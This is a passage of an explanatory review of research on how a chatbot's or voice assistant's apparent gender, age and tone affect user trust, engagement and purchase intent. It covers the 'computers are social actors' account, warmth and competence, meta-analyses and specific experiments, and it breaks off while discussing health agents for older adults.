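# How a chatbot's apparent age, gender and tone affect engagement, trust and purchase intent

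## What persona cues are and how their effects are measured

A persona cue is any feature of a chatbot or voice assistant from which users infer human traits such as age, gender or mood. Suppose a voice assistant recommends an office chair to shoppers, who are randomly assigned to hear either the voice of a woman in her twenties or that of a man in his forties. The chair, price and wording stay the same. If shoppers who hear one voice buy more chairs, the voice probably caused the difference. Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with spoken product reviews in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*.

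In random assignment, chance decides which chatbot voice each shopper gets, for example by a coin flip. The two groups will then be about equally old, rich and in need of a chair, so none of those things can explain a gap in sales. If shoppers picked their own voice, the gap might only reflect which kinds of people like each voice.

The same logic applies to text. The term "conversational agent" covers any system that converses with a user by text or voice, and the designers of such systems control a fair number of cues:

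- Name. "Emma" suggests a woman, "Harold" an older man, and "ShopBot" a machine.
- Picture or avatar. A face conveys gender and age at once. Even a bow or a hat on a cartoon can suggest a gender.
- Pronouns. A company that calls its assistant "she" gives it a gender. An assistant that calls itself "I" seems more like a person than one that writes "this system".
- Pitch. Listeners tend to hear higher voices as younger and lower voices as older. They also hear a synthetic voice at around 220 hertz as female and one at around 115 hertz as male.
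- Speech rate. Slow speech can suggest age, and fast speech youth or an outgoing character.
- Wording. Thanks, contractions and exclamation marks suggest friendliness, while formal phrasing suggests distance or professionalism.
- Emoji. These mostly suggest a cheerful mood, and perhaps youth.

Apparent age and perceived gender are the age and gender that users attribute to an agent, which don't always match what the designer intended. A single cue can also affect both. Lowering a voice's pitch to make it sound older will probably make it sound more masculine too, so an experiment on age can easily end up testing gender as well.

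### Why people might respond to a machine's age or gender

People may respond to a chatbot's apparent age even though nearly everyone knows it has none. The usual explanation is the "computers are social actors" account, which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford developed in the 1990s. They held that people automatically apply social habits to machines without believing that the machines deserve it. For almost all of human history only living creatures gave off rich social signals, so on this view the brain never developed a separate way of responding to a computer that gives praise. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of experiments in which people "mindlessly" applied social rules, including gender stereotypes, to computers. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that even users who explicitly denied that computers warrant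 social treatment reacted this way.

The best-known demonstration, by Nass and colleagues in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. Participants learned twenty facts about American culture from a program on a desktop computer and took a test, and the program then displayed praise for its own teaching. Ten people rated the program on the same computer, and ten others rated it on an identical computer in another room. People usually rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does. The same pattern appeared here, with an average rating of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one.

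Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and the original scripts. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), was −0.03. If one group rates a chatbot 5.5 on average, another rates it 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so −0.03 is negligible.

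Heyselaar concluded from the failed replication that people treat a machine socially only while the technology is new. Heyselaar also suggests that people today may assume all computers share data, and so may have been polite on both computers. The original team had deliberately removed persona cues from the computer, which had no voice or picture and never referred to itself as "I". The failed replication is therefore evidence against the claim that people respond socially to any computer, but much weaker evidence about a chatbot called Emma with a warm voice.

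*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* makes roughly this case for large language models, because they are still emerging and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer could. This expectation still has to be tested. The older experiments also typically used a single session with a fixed-rule program, as *The User-In-Context Framework* points out, so they are a weak guide to chatbots that remember their users between sessions.

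### Warmth and competence

If people do treat machines socially, researchers need to know what they judge. Psychologists often use the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002. It reduces first impressions to warmth, which is whether others mean well, and competence, which is whether they have the means to reach their goals. According to *The neural representation of stereotype content*, people infer warmth from whether a group seems to cooperate or compete, and competence from its status, power and resources.

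In this model, older adults tend to be stereotyped as high in warmth and low in competence, according to research cited in *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI's GPT 4o model*. If that stereotype carries over to machines, an assistant that sounds seventy should seem kind but somewhat lacking in competence, and whether this helps or hurts would depend on what it is selling.

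Researchers measure warmth and competence with short questionnaires. In the robot study *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, participants rated on seven-point scales how friendly, well-intentioned, warm, good-natured and sincere the robot seemed, and how competent, confident, capable, efficient, intelligent and skilful. The researchers dropped "trustworthy", the sixth item on the standard warmth scale. If it were included, warmth would correlate with trust partly because the two questionnaires would overlap. Measuring human-likeness requires separate questions. *The Right Kind of Human-Like* (Ischen, Wang and Smit, 2026), a study of 373 participants, separated human-like appearance, capacities (such as thinking or feeling) and personality, which includes warmth and competence.

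Designers can greatly change how competent and warm a language model seems. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), the most competent version of a model scored 2.97 points higher on perceived competence than the least competent one, and the warmest version scored 2.83 points higher on perceived warmth than the least warm. People also seem to find an incompetent assistant cold. Raising competence from minimal to medium increased perceived warmth by 1.1 points, though raising it further added nothing.

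### The chain from cue to purchase

Together, these ideas form a causal chain that most research on persona cues assumes, even if only implicitly. A cue (low pitch) leads to a perceived trait (a middle-aged man). That trait leads to a judgement of the agent (he probably knows about chairs), which leads to trust, which in turn leads to behaviour (the shopper buys the chair).

A cue's indirect effect is the part that passes through such intermediate steps. In a simple linear model, its size is the product of the strengths of the links. Suppose each of the four links has a strength of 0.5, meaning that a change of one standard deviation at one step produces a change of half a standard deviation at the next. The cue then shifts behaviour by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06 standard deviations. A voice can therefore change impressions a great deal but have little effect on sales.

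So it matters a lot where along the chain a study takes its measurement. Three outcomes come up again and again.

Engagement is how much users interact with an agent. Researchers measure it through behaviour, such as whether a customer picks up the call, how long they stay, how many messages they send and whether they come back. They also use questionnaires about whether users enjoyed the interaction or would use the agent again.

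Trust is a willingness to rely on the agent when it could let you down. Researchers can measure it with questionnaires about how reliable the agent seems, or by recording whether people follow its advice or stake money on it. Questionnaires are more common. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, of which 24 used only self-report and two used only behaviour. Twelve of the 33 didn't define trust, and the rest drew on nine different sources for their definitions, so two studies of trust may not be measuring the same thing.

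Purchase intent is a stated likelihood of buying, typically a rating in answer to a question like "How likely would you be to buy this chair?" Participants can give a high rating without spending any money, so intent can be much higher than the actual sales that shops record.

Careful experimenters check that people perceive a persona cue as intended. Stimulus validation tests a voice or picture on a separate group. Pias and colleagues had 78 listeners rate the tone and age of their voices before the main experiment. In a manipulation check, the study's own participants answer the same kind of question, such as "How cheerful did the assistant sound?" Without this check, a null result could mean either that cheerfulness doesn't matter or that participants didn't notice it.

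An interaction effect occurs when the effect of one cue depends on another. For example, listeners might rate a young female voice 5 and a middle-aged female voice 4, but a young male voice 4 and a middle-aged male voice 5. Being young would raise the rating of a female voice by a point and lower that of a male voice by a point. A study that compared only the average ratings for each age would miss this, because both averages would be the same.

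### Which links have broad support

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one average. Two large meta-analyses cover customer service and sales, and they overlap because the second updates the dataset of the first. Both compare automated agents with human staff. Neither compares a young voice with an old one, so they can't show that a given cue produces the impression its designer wants, but they are relevant to the later links.

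In *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026) drew on 354 studies to pool correlations among customers' impressions, their appraisals (which include both judgement and trust) and their intentions towards the firm, such as buying or returning. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Link | Pooled correlation | Effect sizes (participants) |
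|---|---|---|
| Perceived warmth and appraisal of the agent | .67 | 13 (3,641) |
| Perceived competence and appraisal of the agent | .61 | 9 (1,547) |
| Appraisal of the agent and intention | .70 | 16 (4,919) |
| Appraisal of the firm and intention | .73 | 54 (36,331) |

These correlations are strong, but they probably overstate how closely the steps in the chain are linked. The answers being compared often come from the same person in the same sitting, and someone in a good mood may rate everything highly.

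Miederer and colleagues also fitted a model of how the impressions affect intentions. Multiplying and adding the coefficients along its statistically significant paths gives a total effect on intention of about 0.09 for warmth and 0.37 for competence. By contrast, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier work in which warmth had the stronger influence on trust in AI. The conflict may be partly a statistical artefact. Taken separately, warmth and competence correlate with intention almost equally (.58 and .62), and when two impressions overlap this much, small changes in the data can change how much of the effect the model attributes to each.

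A model in which human-likeness, warmth and competence arise side by side fitted the data much better than one in which an agent must seem human before it can seem warm or competent. Designers might therefore be able to make a chatbot seem warm without having it pretend to be a person. The evidence on human-likeness is thin, though, and its correlation with intention comes from a single sample of 205 people.

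Using a chatbot instead of a person appears to affect customers' behaviour less than their opinions and intentions. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 studies with about 282,000 respondents. Customers responded slightly worse to automated agents than to people, with an average correlation of −.127. This corresponds to a Cohen's d of about −0.26 (d = 2r/√(1 − r²)), a small effect. For chatbots alone, the gap was −.237 for appraisals of the agent and −.087 for intentions towards the firm. For actual behaviour towards the firm, such as buying, the gap was within .06 of zero.

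Gelbrich and colleagues take this to mean that customers may be sceptical of machines but buy from them as they would from people. They may be right, but the behavioural figure for chatbots is based on seven effect sizes and has a standard error of .111, so the true effect could be larger than the gap in perceived competence (−.132). Only 30 per cent of the studies involved a real interaction, and the rest used scenarios.

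*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies in which the machine and the human partner performed equally well. People rated the machines as less competent than the humans (−0.46, on a measure similar to Cohen's d) and less likeable (−0.35). Yet they relied on them just as much, with a gap of −0.02 in behavioural trust, and the gap of −0.11 in questionnaire trust was not statistically significant. If impressions drove trust as strongly as the correlations suggest, people should have trusted the machines less than they did. Perhaps people who can see that an agent does the job rely on it whatever they think of its personality.

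Among these meta-analyses, the closest evidence on persona cues is a side analysis of names and appearance by Gelbrich and colleagues. Chatbots with a name performed about as well as human staff (predicted correlation −.010), as did chatbots with little human-like appearance (−.005). Cartoonish or stylised figures did worst. But this analysis compares studies that named their chatbot with studies that didn't, and those studies may also differ in product, country or software quality. Isolating the effect of a name would require an experiment that randomly assigns customers to the same chatbot with or without one.

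## Gender cues and trust

Designers can give a chatbot a gender through its name alone, and researchers have three main ideas about how this affects trust. The first is that people trust female agents more, whatever the task. The second is that people trust an agent more when its gender fits the stereotype of its task, so they would trust a male agent more to sell power tools and a female one more to give childcare advice. The third is that people trust agents of their own gender more. All three depend on users seeing the agent as having a gender.

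### How people assign a gender to a chatbot

People who have to pick a gender for ChatGPT usually pick male, even though it has no human name or face. Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, showed 501 people short videos of the chatbot doing tasks such as explaining evolution or helping with code. About half then had to choose between male and female, and 75 per cent chose male. The others rated its gender on an eight-point scale, and their average was half a point to the male side of the midpoint (d = 0.42).

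A less direct test gave the same result. Wong and Kim told 400 people only that ChatGPT was an AI chatbot that could hold conversations, then asked them to give it a human first name and say which gender they associated with that name. Fifteen per cent answered "neither", and 81 per cent of the rest said male. The most common name was Chad, which sounds like ChatGPT, but when the researchers dropped every name beginning with "Ch", 78 per cent of the remaining names were still male.

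However, people rarely pick a gender when they don't have to. In another of Wong and Kim's studies, 93 per cent of those who could answer "neutral" did so, 7 per cent chose male and nobody chose female. Verasight's *Most Americans say ChatGPT has no gender*, a survey of 1,000 US adults in December 2025, gives even less support to a male default. 82 per cent answered that ChatGPT has no gender, 7 per cent that it is female and 5 per cent that it is male. With a margin of error of 3.2 points, the last two figures are too close to tell apart. The male default is probably a weak association that appears when a question forces people to choose a gender, and most users may not have it in mind while they chat.

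The gender people perceive in ChatGPT is easy to reverse. Wong and Kim showed 300 people a video of ChatGPT either summarising an article or giving emotional support. The average rating was slightly male after the summary and slightly female after the emotional support (d = 0.56). Wong and Kim put this down to stereotypes that link men with competence and women with warmth. If they are right, people infer an agent's gender partly from what it does.

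Newer models still seem slightly masculine when told to be neutral. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 US adults each hold five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. For each chat, the researchers told the model how masculine or feminine to seem, on a scale from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6), and participants rated it on the same scale. Models told to seem "neither masculine nor feminine" scored 2.73 on average, slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint of 3. This isn't quite the models' default, because they had been instructed to be neutral.

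The extreme personas came across as milder than the instructions implied. Models playing feminine characters wrote longer messages with words like "aww" and "sweetie", while those playing masculine characters wrote shorter, blunter ones. The subject of conversation also affected perceived gender. One participant rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because its knowledge of mixed martial arts reminded them of their husband or brother.

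In some languages, a single word can give a chatbot an apparent gender. Japanese has several words for "I", and *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) tested how people perceived ChatGPT when it used each of them. It seemed feminine when it used "atashi" and masculine when it used "boku" or "ore". When it used "watashi" written in Chinese characters, participants most often saw no clear gender.

A voice usually leaves much less doubt about gender. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023), an experiment with 40 people, listeners rated voices from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine). The feminine voice scored 1.14 and the masculine one 4.89. A third voice, meant to be ambiguous, scored 3.93, so it sounded fairly masculine too.

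### Do people trust female agents more?

Most customer-service chatbots have female characteristics, as Rese and Witthohn point out. The usual reasoning is that people stereotype women as warm and should find it easier to trust an assistant that seems to mean well. Female agents may also seem more human. Listeners in the 40-person voice experiment found the feminine voice more human-like than the masculine one.

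*Why Female Virtual Conversational Agents Exhibit Greater Social Presence* reports two studies, one with avatars and one with chatbots, on how an agent's gender might affect social presence, the feeling of being with another social being. Researchers of online shopping often treat social presence as a source of trust. Both studies split warmth into sociability (being friendly and likeable) and morality (being honest and fair). In both, female agents seemed more sociable, and agents that seemed more sociable had greater social presence. Neither study found a similar indirect effect through morality.

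This matters for trust because a shopper who wonders whether a chatbot is hiding a cheaper product cares more about its honesty than its friendliness. A female agent may well seem friendlier without seeming more honest. An indirect effect also doesn't guarantee an overall one, since female agents could gain social presence by seeming sociable but lose about as much for another reason.

Helme-Guizon, Broyer and colleagues (2025), in *Warm Her, competent Him*, randomly assigned 474 people to a male or a female chatbot. They found that the chatbot's gender affected neither its perceived agency (roughly, how capable and assertive it seemed) nor its perceived communality (how caring it seemed). Higher perceived communality was associated with more trust and, through trust, with a greater intention to use the chatbot. So warmth probably helps, but a female persona isn't a reliable way to make a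 chatbot seem warmer.

In *Gender and task alignment influences the credibility of feminine but not masculine...*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) also did not find a general preference for female assistants. Their participants judged the credibility of assistants that appeared male or female, based on competence, trustworthiness and goodwill.

The clearest null result is in *How Social Cues Influence the Perception of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Brünker, Hofeditz and Lekscha, 2025). German-speaking participants used a chatbot to help them choose a co-worker for a project. The chatbot introduced itself as "Pia" in a female voice or "Tom" in a male voice, or had no name or voice. Average trust was 3.89 for both Pia and Tom, and 3.90 for the nameless chatbot.

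The paper's inconsistencies call for some caution. Its abstract reports 179 participants and a positive effect of gender cues on sympathy and competence, but its results section covers 198 participants and doesn't include that effect. The researchers had calculated that they needed 264. About 132 people talked to Pia or Tom, too few to rule out a true gap of up to a third of a standard deviation in either direction. The participants' gender made more difference than the agent's, as women trusted the chatbots more than men did.

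Female agents may have an advantage when they make mistakes. Toader and colleagues (2020) reported that people forgave a female chatbot's errors more readily than a male one's, although errors lowered trust and perceived competence overall. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) cites a similar result for voice assistants, with male users preferring apologetic feminine assistants to masculine ones. One explanation is that people expect women to be warm and apologetic, so an apology sounds more natural in a female voice.

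If that's right, experiments in which the agent works properly would miss the effect. The effect also wouldn't help companies much, since users have less to forgive when an agent makes fewer mistakes.

### Does the agent's gender need to fit its task?

Gender stereotypes are often about who is good at what. If users apply them to machines, a male-sounding agent should seem more expert on cars and a female-sounding one on relationships. In an early study, Nass, Moon and Green (1997) reported that people rated a computer with a female voice as a better teacher of love and relationships, and a worse teacher of technical subjects, than one with a male voice.

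People do seem to expect chatbots to fit gender stereotypes. In *How Can I Help You* (Pinelli, Sarda and Bry, 2023), participants thought a chatbot with no gender should be more masculine in stereotypically male situations and more feminine in stereotypically female ones. According to Grassini et al. (2026), people also evaluate robots more positively when their gender fits the stereotype of the job, for example in healthcare or security. But an opinion about what an agent should be like isn't the same as trust in one, and people may not care much about a mismatch once the agent is helping them.

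A 2024 study by Jeon, cited by Brünker and colleagues, found that users trusted male-voiced agents more in functional settings, where they want to get something done. In experiential settings, where they are there more to enjoy the interaction, female-voiced agents were better at creating common ground with them.

Videira and DeAndrea gave assistants either a stereotypically feminine task or a stereotypically masculine one. Assistants that participants perceived as very feminine had the highest credibility of any assistants on feminine tasks and the lowest on masculine tasks. The credibility of assistants perceived as masculine didn't depend on the task.

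This would explain the lack of an overall preference. People like a very feminine assistant more for some tasks and less for others, so an average across tasks shows little difference. Such a persona is therefore somewhat risky for a company. It might help a shop that sells baby clothes and hurt one that sells car parts, and a department store could see both effects.

Femininity may be the only gender cue that counts because people treat masculinity as the norm, as Fadaei and colleagues suggest. This could also be why an apparently neutral style still seems slightly masculine. On that view, users don't notice a masculine assistant's gender or ask whether it suits the task, but a very feminine style makes them think of gender and its stereotypes. This is only a guess, but it fits the evidence on default gender.

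The result concerns assistants that participants *perceived* as very feminine, and experimenters can randomly assign a voice but not how people perceive it. People who hold strong gender stereotypes may be quicker both to hear a voice as very feminine and to doubt it on masculine subjects. The pattern would then partly reflect the listeners, and making a voice more feminine might not produce it in other people. The task alone can also change how feminine an agent seems, as in Wong and Kim's therapist video.

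### Do people trust agents of their own gender?

According to similarity-attraction theory, people like and trust others who resemble them. Researchers have found signs of this with machines. For example, people tend to choose an on-screen health agent of their own age and gender, and a study of virtual agents in job interviews linked shared gender to greater trustworthiness.

*Match or Mismatch* (Reinkemeier and Gnewuch, 2022) reviews that evidence and tests the idea in voice shopping. The 380 participants listened to a recording, about two minutes long, of a customer buying a book through a voice assistant, and imagined being the customer. The assistant spoke in one of two synthetic German voices, "Hans" or "Vicki". The researchers also made each voice sound either extraverted (faster, louder and higher) or introverted (slower, quieter and lower), using the same script.

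Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the assistant's integrity (its honesty), competence and benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) on seven-point scales. They also rated their own extraversion and the assistant's. The half of the sample with the most similar pairs of ratings counted as personality matches.

| Average trust in the assistant's | Different gender | Same gender | Different personality | Similar personality |
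|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 4.65 | 4.75 | 4.38 | 5.02 |
| Competence | 5.22 | 5.40 | 5.04 | 5.56 |
| Benevolence | 4.78 | 4.95 | 4.56 | 5.16 |

Sharing a gender made almost no difference, with Cohen's d between 0.07 and 0.14 and no statistically significant gaps. Sharing a personality had a clearer effect, with d between 0.40 and 0.45.

The personality result is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because participants were not randomly assigned to a match. Whether they matched the assistant depended on how they rated it, and the ratings included words like "cheerful" and "enthusiastic". People who think of themselves as cheerful and happened to like the assistant would probably rate it as cheerful too and trust it more, so liking could have produced both the match and the trust.

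Reinkemeier and Gnewuch found one exception to the null result on gender. Matching the assistant's gender to the user's raised trust in its benevolence with Vicki, but lowered it slightly, though not significantly, with Hans. They suggest that people are used to female assistants. There may be a simpler explanation. The matched users were women with Vicki and men with Hans, so with both voices women trusted the assistant's benevolence more than men did, as they did in the sample as a whole. The exception would then reflect the user's gender rather than similarity to the assistant.

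Matching is also complicated because men and women perceive the same agent's gender slightly differently. In the 40-person voice experiment, men rated the assistants as slightly more feminine than women did. Fadaei and colleagues found the same in text chats when the models played a neutral or only mildly gendered role. An agent designed to be neutral might therefore seem slightly feminine to men and slightly masculine to women, so both groups might see it as a little unlike themselves. The differences are small, so this probably matters more for theory than for design.

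### Trust in a game played for money

The studies so far mostly asked people how much they trusted an agent. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024; published in *iScience* in 2025) used a game in which trust could cost participants money.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate ("go team") or defect ("go solo"). Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator got 100. The cooperator does worst in that case, getting 0 points in the similar version described in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. Defecting therefore earns more points whatever the other player does (100 rather than 70, or 30 rather than 0), but if both defect, each gets 30 instead of 70.

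Bazazi and colleagues recruited 402 people in the UK and converted their points into a cash bonus. Each participant played single rounds against a series of partners, and a label described each one as a human or an AI bot and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with any gender. In reality a computer picked all the partners' moves at random, so any difference in how people treated them came from the labels. These are the percentages who cooperated:

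| Partner's label | Human | AI bot |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2 | 55.0 |
| Male | 39.1 | 40.3 |
| Non-binary | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| No gender | 49.0 | 48.5 |

People were much more willing to cooperate with "female" partners than with "male" ones, whether the partner was a bot or a human. The gap for bots was almost 15 points, far larger than any gap in the questionnaire studies.

Participants also predicted what each partner would do, so the researchers could tell why participants defected. Those who defected expecting the partner to defect were acting out of distrust, while those who expected cooperation were exploiting the partner. Exploitation accounted for 18 per cent of defections against male partners and 49 per cent against female partners, and was most common against female AI. Bazazi and colleagues conclude that people exploit female-labelled agents and distrust male-labelled ones.

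People seem to have exploited female partners more often mainly because they trusted them more often, which gave them more chances to do so. When the study's figures for humans and bots are combined, about 73 per cent of participants expected a female partner to cooperate, against about 40 per cent for a male one. Among those who expected cooperation, about 28 per cent defected anyway, with almost no difference between female and male partners. This calculation doesn't separate bots from humans, so female-labelled AI may still be a special case.

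The game offers only modest support for the idea that people trust bots of their own gender more. Women cooperated with 61 per cent of female bots and 44 per cent of male ones, but men also favoured female bots, cooperating with 48 per cent of them and 36 per cent of male ones.

Bazazi and colleagues also suggest that giving an AI a gender can make people more cooperative with it, because earlier studies with genderless AI found a wider gap between cooperation with AI and with humans. Their own data don't really show this, since the gap was about as small for bots that identified with no gender (48.5 per cent cooperation, against 49.0 for humans with the same label) as it was for gendered bots. The gap also varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 36 per cent of American participants cooperated with AI and 49 per cent with humans, while in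 Japan the two figures were almost the same.

### Why the results conflict

Differences in task explain much of why gender mattered in some experiments and not in others. It made no difference when people were buying a book or choosing a co-worker, which aren't strongly male or female tasks. Videira and DeAndrea chose tasks that do carry a gender stereotype, and gender mattered. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not an obviously gendered task either, but it depends entirely on whether the partner means well, which is what the stereotype of female warmth is about. When a shopper needs advice on a laptop, competence matters as well, so a warm persona should help less.

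The medium is a worse explanation. Reinkemeier and Gnewuch's participants heard a clearly male or female voice for a whole conversation and barely responded to its gender, while Bazazi and colleagues found a large effect with a few words and an icon. A voice conveys gender more clearly than text, so the voice experiment should have found the larger effect.

Weak gender cues might explain some of the null results. Pia and Tom introduced themselves by voice, but the rest of the conversation was text, and Fadaei and colleagues showed that even personas explicitly instructed to be very masculine or feminine come across as fairly moderate in text. Participants may have half forgotten Pia's gender by the time they rated her. Weak cues can't explain the result for Hans and Vicki, whose gender was audible throughout.

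A difference in study design may matter more than either. Bazazi and colleagues showed every participant all the labels in turn, changing little else between rounds. People who meet a "male" bot right after a "female" one are bound to notice the contrast, and may feel that the researchers want them to respond to it. Brünker and colleagues, Helme-Guizon and colleagues, and Reinkemeier and Gnewuch showed each participant only one agent, and found little or no effect. Customers normally meet one agent at a time too, including on automated sales and debt-collection calls, so these experiments are probably the better guide to how customers respond.

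The three experiments are still too small to rule out a modest effect. An experiment needs roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, and the largest of the three had 474 in total. A proper test of task matching would need even more people, because it has to compare the gap between male and female agents on one task with the gap on another.

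## Apparent age and trust

Researchers know much less about how an agent's apparent age affects trust than about how its gender does. The main experiments on gender tested around 400 people each, and one of them put participants' money at stake. The most direct test of age had 150 participants, and even its "older" voices sounded about 40. Two other experiments had about 200 people each but did not ask about trust. It is also easy to confuse the agent's apparent age with the user's own age, which sometimes has the larger effect.

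### Making an agent seem young or old

Changing a chatbot's apparent age takes more work with a voice than with a picture, where a designer only has to draw or generate a young or an old face. For *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, a 2024 dissertation at North Carolina State University, Goodman made a younger and an older version of each of two Amazon synthetic voices, one male and one female. Goodman raised the pitch by 5 per cent for the younger versions. For the older ones, Goodman lowered it by 12 per cent, cut the speed by 15 per cent and added a slight waver to imitate the shakiness of an ageing voice.

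Listeners heard the age difference between the voices, but it was much smaller than intended. On average they put the two male voices at 34 and 43, and the two female voices at 32 and 39. Hardly anyone thought any of the voices belonged to someone over 65. But for each voice, more than 90 per cent of listeners identified the intended gender.

Goodman couldn't easily have made the voices sound older, because slowing them to below 80 per cent of their original speed made them sound unnatural. Listeners also tend to overestimate the age of young speakers and underestimate that of old ones, according to research that Goodman cites, which would shift estimates towards middle age.

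Two earlier studies, by Huff and colleagues (2020) and Watkins (2021), created voices that listeners judged to be in their early to mid fifties. But they used different base voices for the young and old versions, so the voices may have differed in more than age. Goodman altered the same base voice each time, so the comparison is cleaner but the age cue is weaker.

Pictures can suggest a wider range of ages, though they aren't very precise either. *Bits and Biases* (Macieira, Costa Pinto and colleagues, 2025) used a drawing of an older man whom people judged to be 59 on average, but their guesses varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 20 years. With a more realistic picture, the average guess fell to 45.

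### One chatbot with a young and an old face

Macieira and colleagues used these pictures to test whether the stereotype of older people as warm but less competent carries over to chatbots. Participants watched a recorded chat in which a chatbot called Dave helped a user choose a wireless mouse. Everyone saw the same text, but Dave's picture showed either a younger or an older man, assigned at random. Participants then rated Dave's warmth and competence on nine-point scales.

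The first experiment used drawings and the second used realistic images that looked like photographs. AI generated the pictures for both, and each experiment had 202 valid participants. These are the average results:

| Picture of Dave | Perceived age | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, drawing | 28 | 5.94 | 6.57 |
| Old, drawing | 59 | 6.01 | 6.49 |
| Young, realistic | 27 | 6.20 | 6.68 |
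| Old, realistic | 45 | 5.63 | 6.27 |

The drawings made practically no difference. With the realistic pictures, people found the younger Dave warmer, contrary to the stereotype. The gap was fairly small (Cohen's d of about 0.32). The younger Dave also scored higher on competence, but that gap was not statistically significant.

Macieira and colleagues suggest that realistic pictures can trigger age stereotypes, while drawings are too abstract to do so. They add that a man who looks 45 may not seem old enough to benefit from the stereotype of the kindly elder. That could explain why the older Dave didn't seem warmer, but not why he seemed colder.

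A simpler explanation is that the younger man in the realistic picture had a friendlier face. Each experiment used only one face for each age, so nobody can tell an effect of age from an effect of that particular face. Testing age properly would take several faces for each age.

The evidence that realism matters is also weak. The warmth result had a p-value of .026, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 2.6 per cent of the time if the pictures made no difference. Researchers who test two outcomes often halve the usual threshold of .05 to .025, which this result would have just missed. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the warmth gap in the second experiment did not differ significantly from the gap in the first (p of about .08). The two experiments may have given noisy estimates of the same small effect.

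Neither experiment measured trust. Miederer and colleagues found that warmth and competence correlate strongly with how customers appraise an agent, so customers might well trust a warmer Dave more. But the effect on trust would probably be smaller than the gap in warmth, which was a third of a standard deviation.

### Younger and older voices giving medical advice

Goodman did measure trust, in a medical setting. The participants were 77 adults aged 18 to 30, recruited from the university's pool of student volunteers, and 73 adults aged 65 or over. Each read descriptions of fictional patients' symptoms, with three possible diagnoses for each patient. A voice assistant then picked one diagnosis and recommended emergency care, an appointment or self-care.

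Everyone heard all four voices, with six scenarios for each. After every recommendation, participants rated how likely they would be to follow it, from 1 to 7. After each set of six they rated their trust in the assistant from 1 to 5. These are the averages, adjusted for how much each person tends to trust machines in general:

| Voice | Perceived age | Trust (1–5) | Likelihood of following advice (1–7) |
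|---|---|---|---|
| Younger male | 34 | 3.29 | 5.92 |
| Older female | 39 | 3.24 | 5.79 |
| Younger female | 32 | 3.19 | 5.73 |
| Older male | 43 | 3.18 | 5.66 |

People trusted the younger male voice significantly more than the younger female and older male voices, and were more willing to follow its advice than that of any other voice. But the choice of voice accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in each of these measures.

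Age alone made even less difference. The two younger voices averaged 3.24 for trust and the two older ones 3.21. If anything, sounding younger seemed to help the male voice slightly and hurt the female one. Pias and colleagues also found that age and gender interact in voice shopping, and an experiment with outbound calls found no overall effect of age.

People may have trusted the younger male voice because it sounded the most human, rather than because of its age. When Goodman invited comments, seven people described it as human-like, compared with one for the younger female voice and none for the older voices. It also drew the fewest complaints about sounding artificial, though these counts are small.

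The content of the advice mattered more than the voice. Among the older participants, the average likelihood of following advice was 6.37 when the assistant recommended emergency care and 5.59 when it recommended self-care, a gap three times as large as the largest gap between voices. People presumably thought it was more dangerous to stay home by mistake than to go to hospital by mistake.

The experiment didn't include a seventy-year-old's voice, so it can't show whether one would gain or lose trust. All the recommendations were also correct, and participants got no feedback on them. Age might matter more when an agent makes mistakes. Goodman describes an experiment by Pak and colleagues (2014) in which an on-screen agent gave diabetes advice of varying reliability. Among older-looking agents, people trusted the man more than the woman when the advice was right 70 per cent of the time. Among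 younger-looking agents, they did so only when it was right 45 per cent of the time.

Watkins gave people a similar diabetes task with voices instead of pictures, and they trusted the young female voice most. Three studies of medical advice therefore differ on which combination of age and gender is best. They also used different media and measures of trust, so a designer shouldn't rely on any one of them.

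### First impressions fade with use

People have preferences about an agent's age when they judge it by appearance alone. Ter Stal, Tabak and colleagues (2019) showed 155 people eight still pictures of possible health coaches, who were young or old, male or female, and experts or peers. Respondents, including elderly ones, tended to prefer young women to old men. The coach's age also affected how likely people said they were to follow its advice.

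These preferences mattered much less once people had used an agent. In *Embodied Conversational Agent Appearance for Health Assessment of Older Adults* (ter Stal, Broekhuis and colleagues, 2020), 20 people with an average age of 72 answered health questionnaires in an app, partly with Sylvia, a young female agent, and partly with Egbert, an older male one. Sylvia's design had been the most popular in the earlier survey and Egbert's the least.

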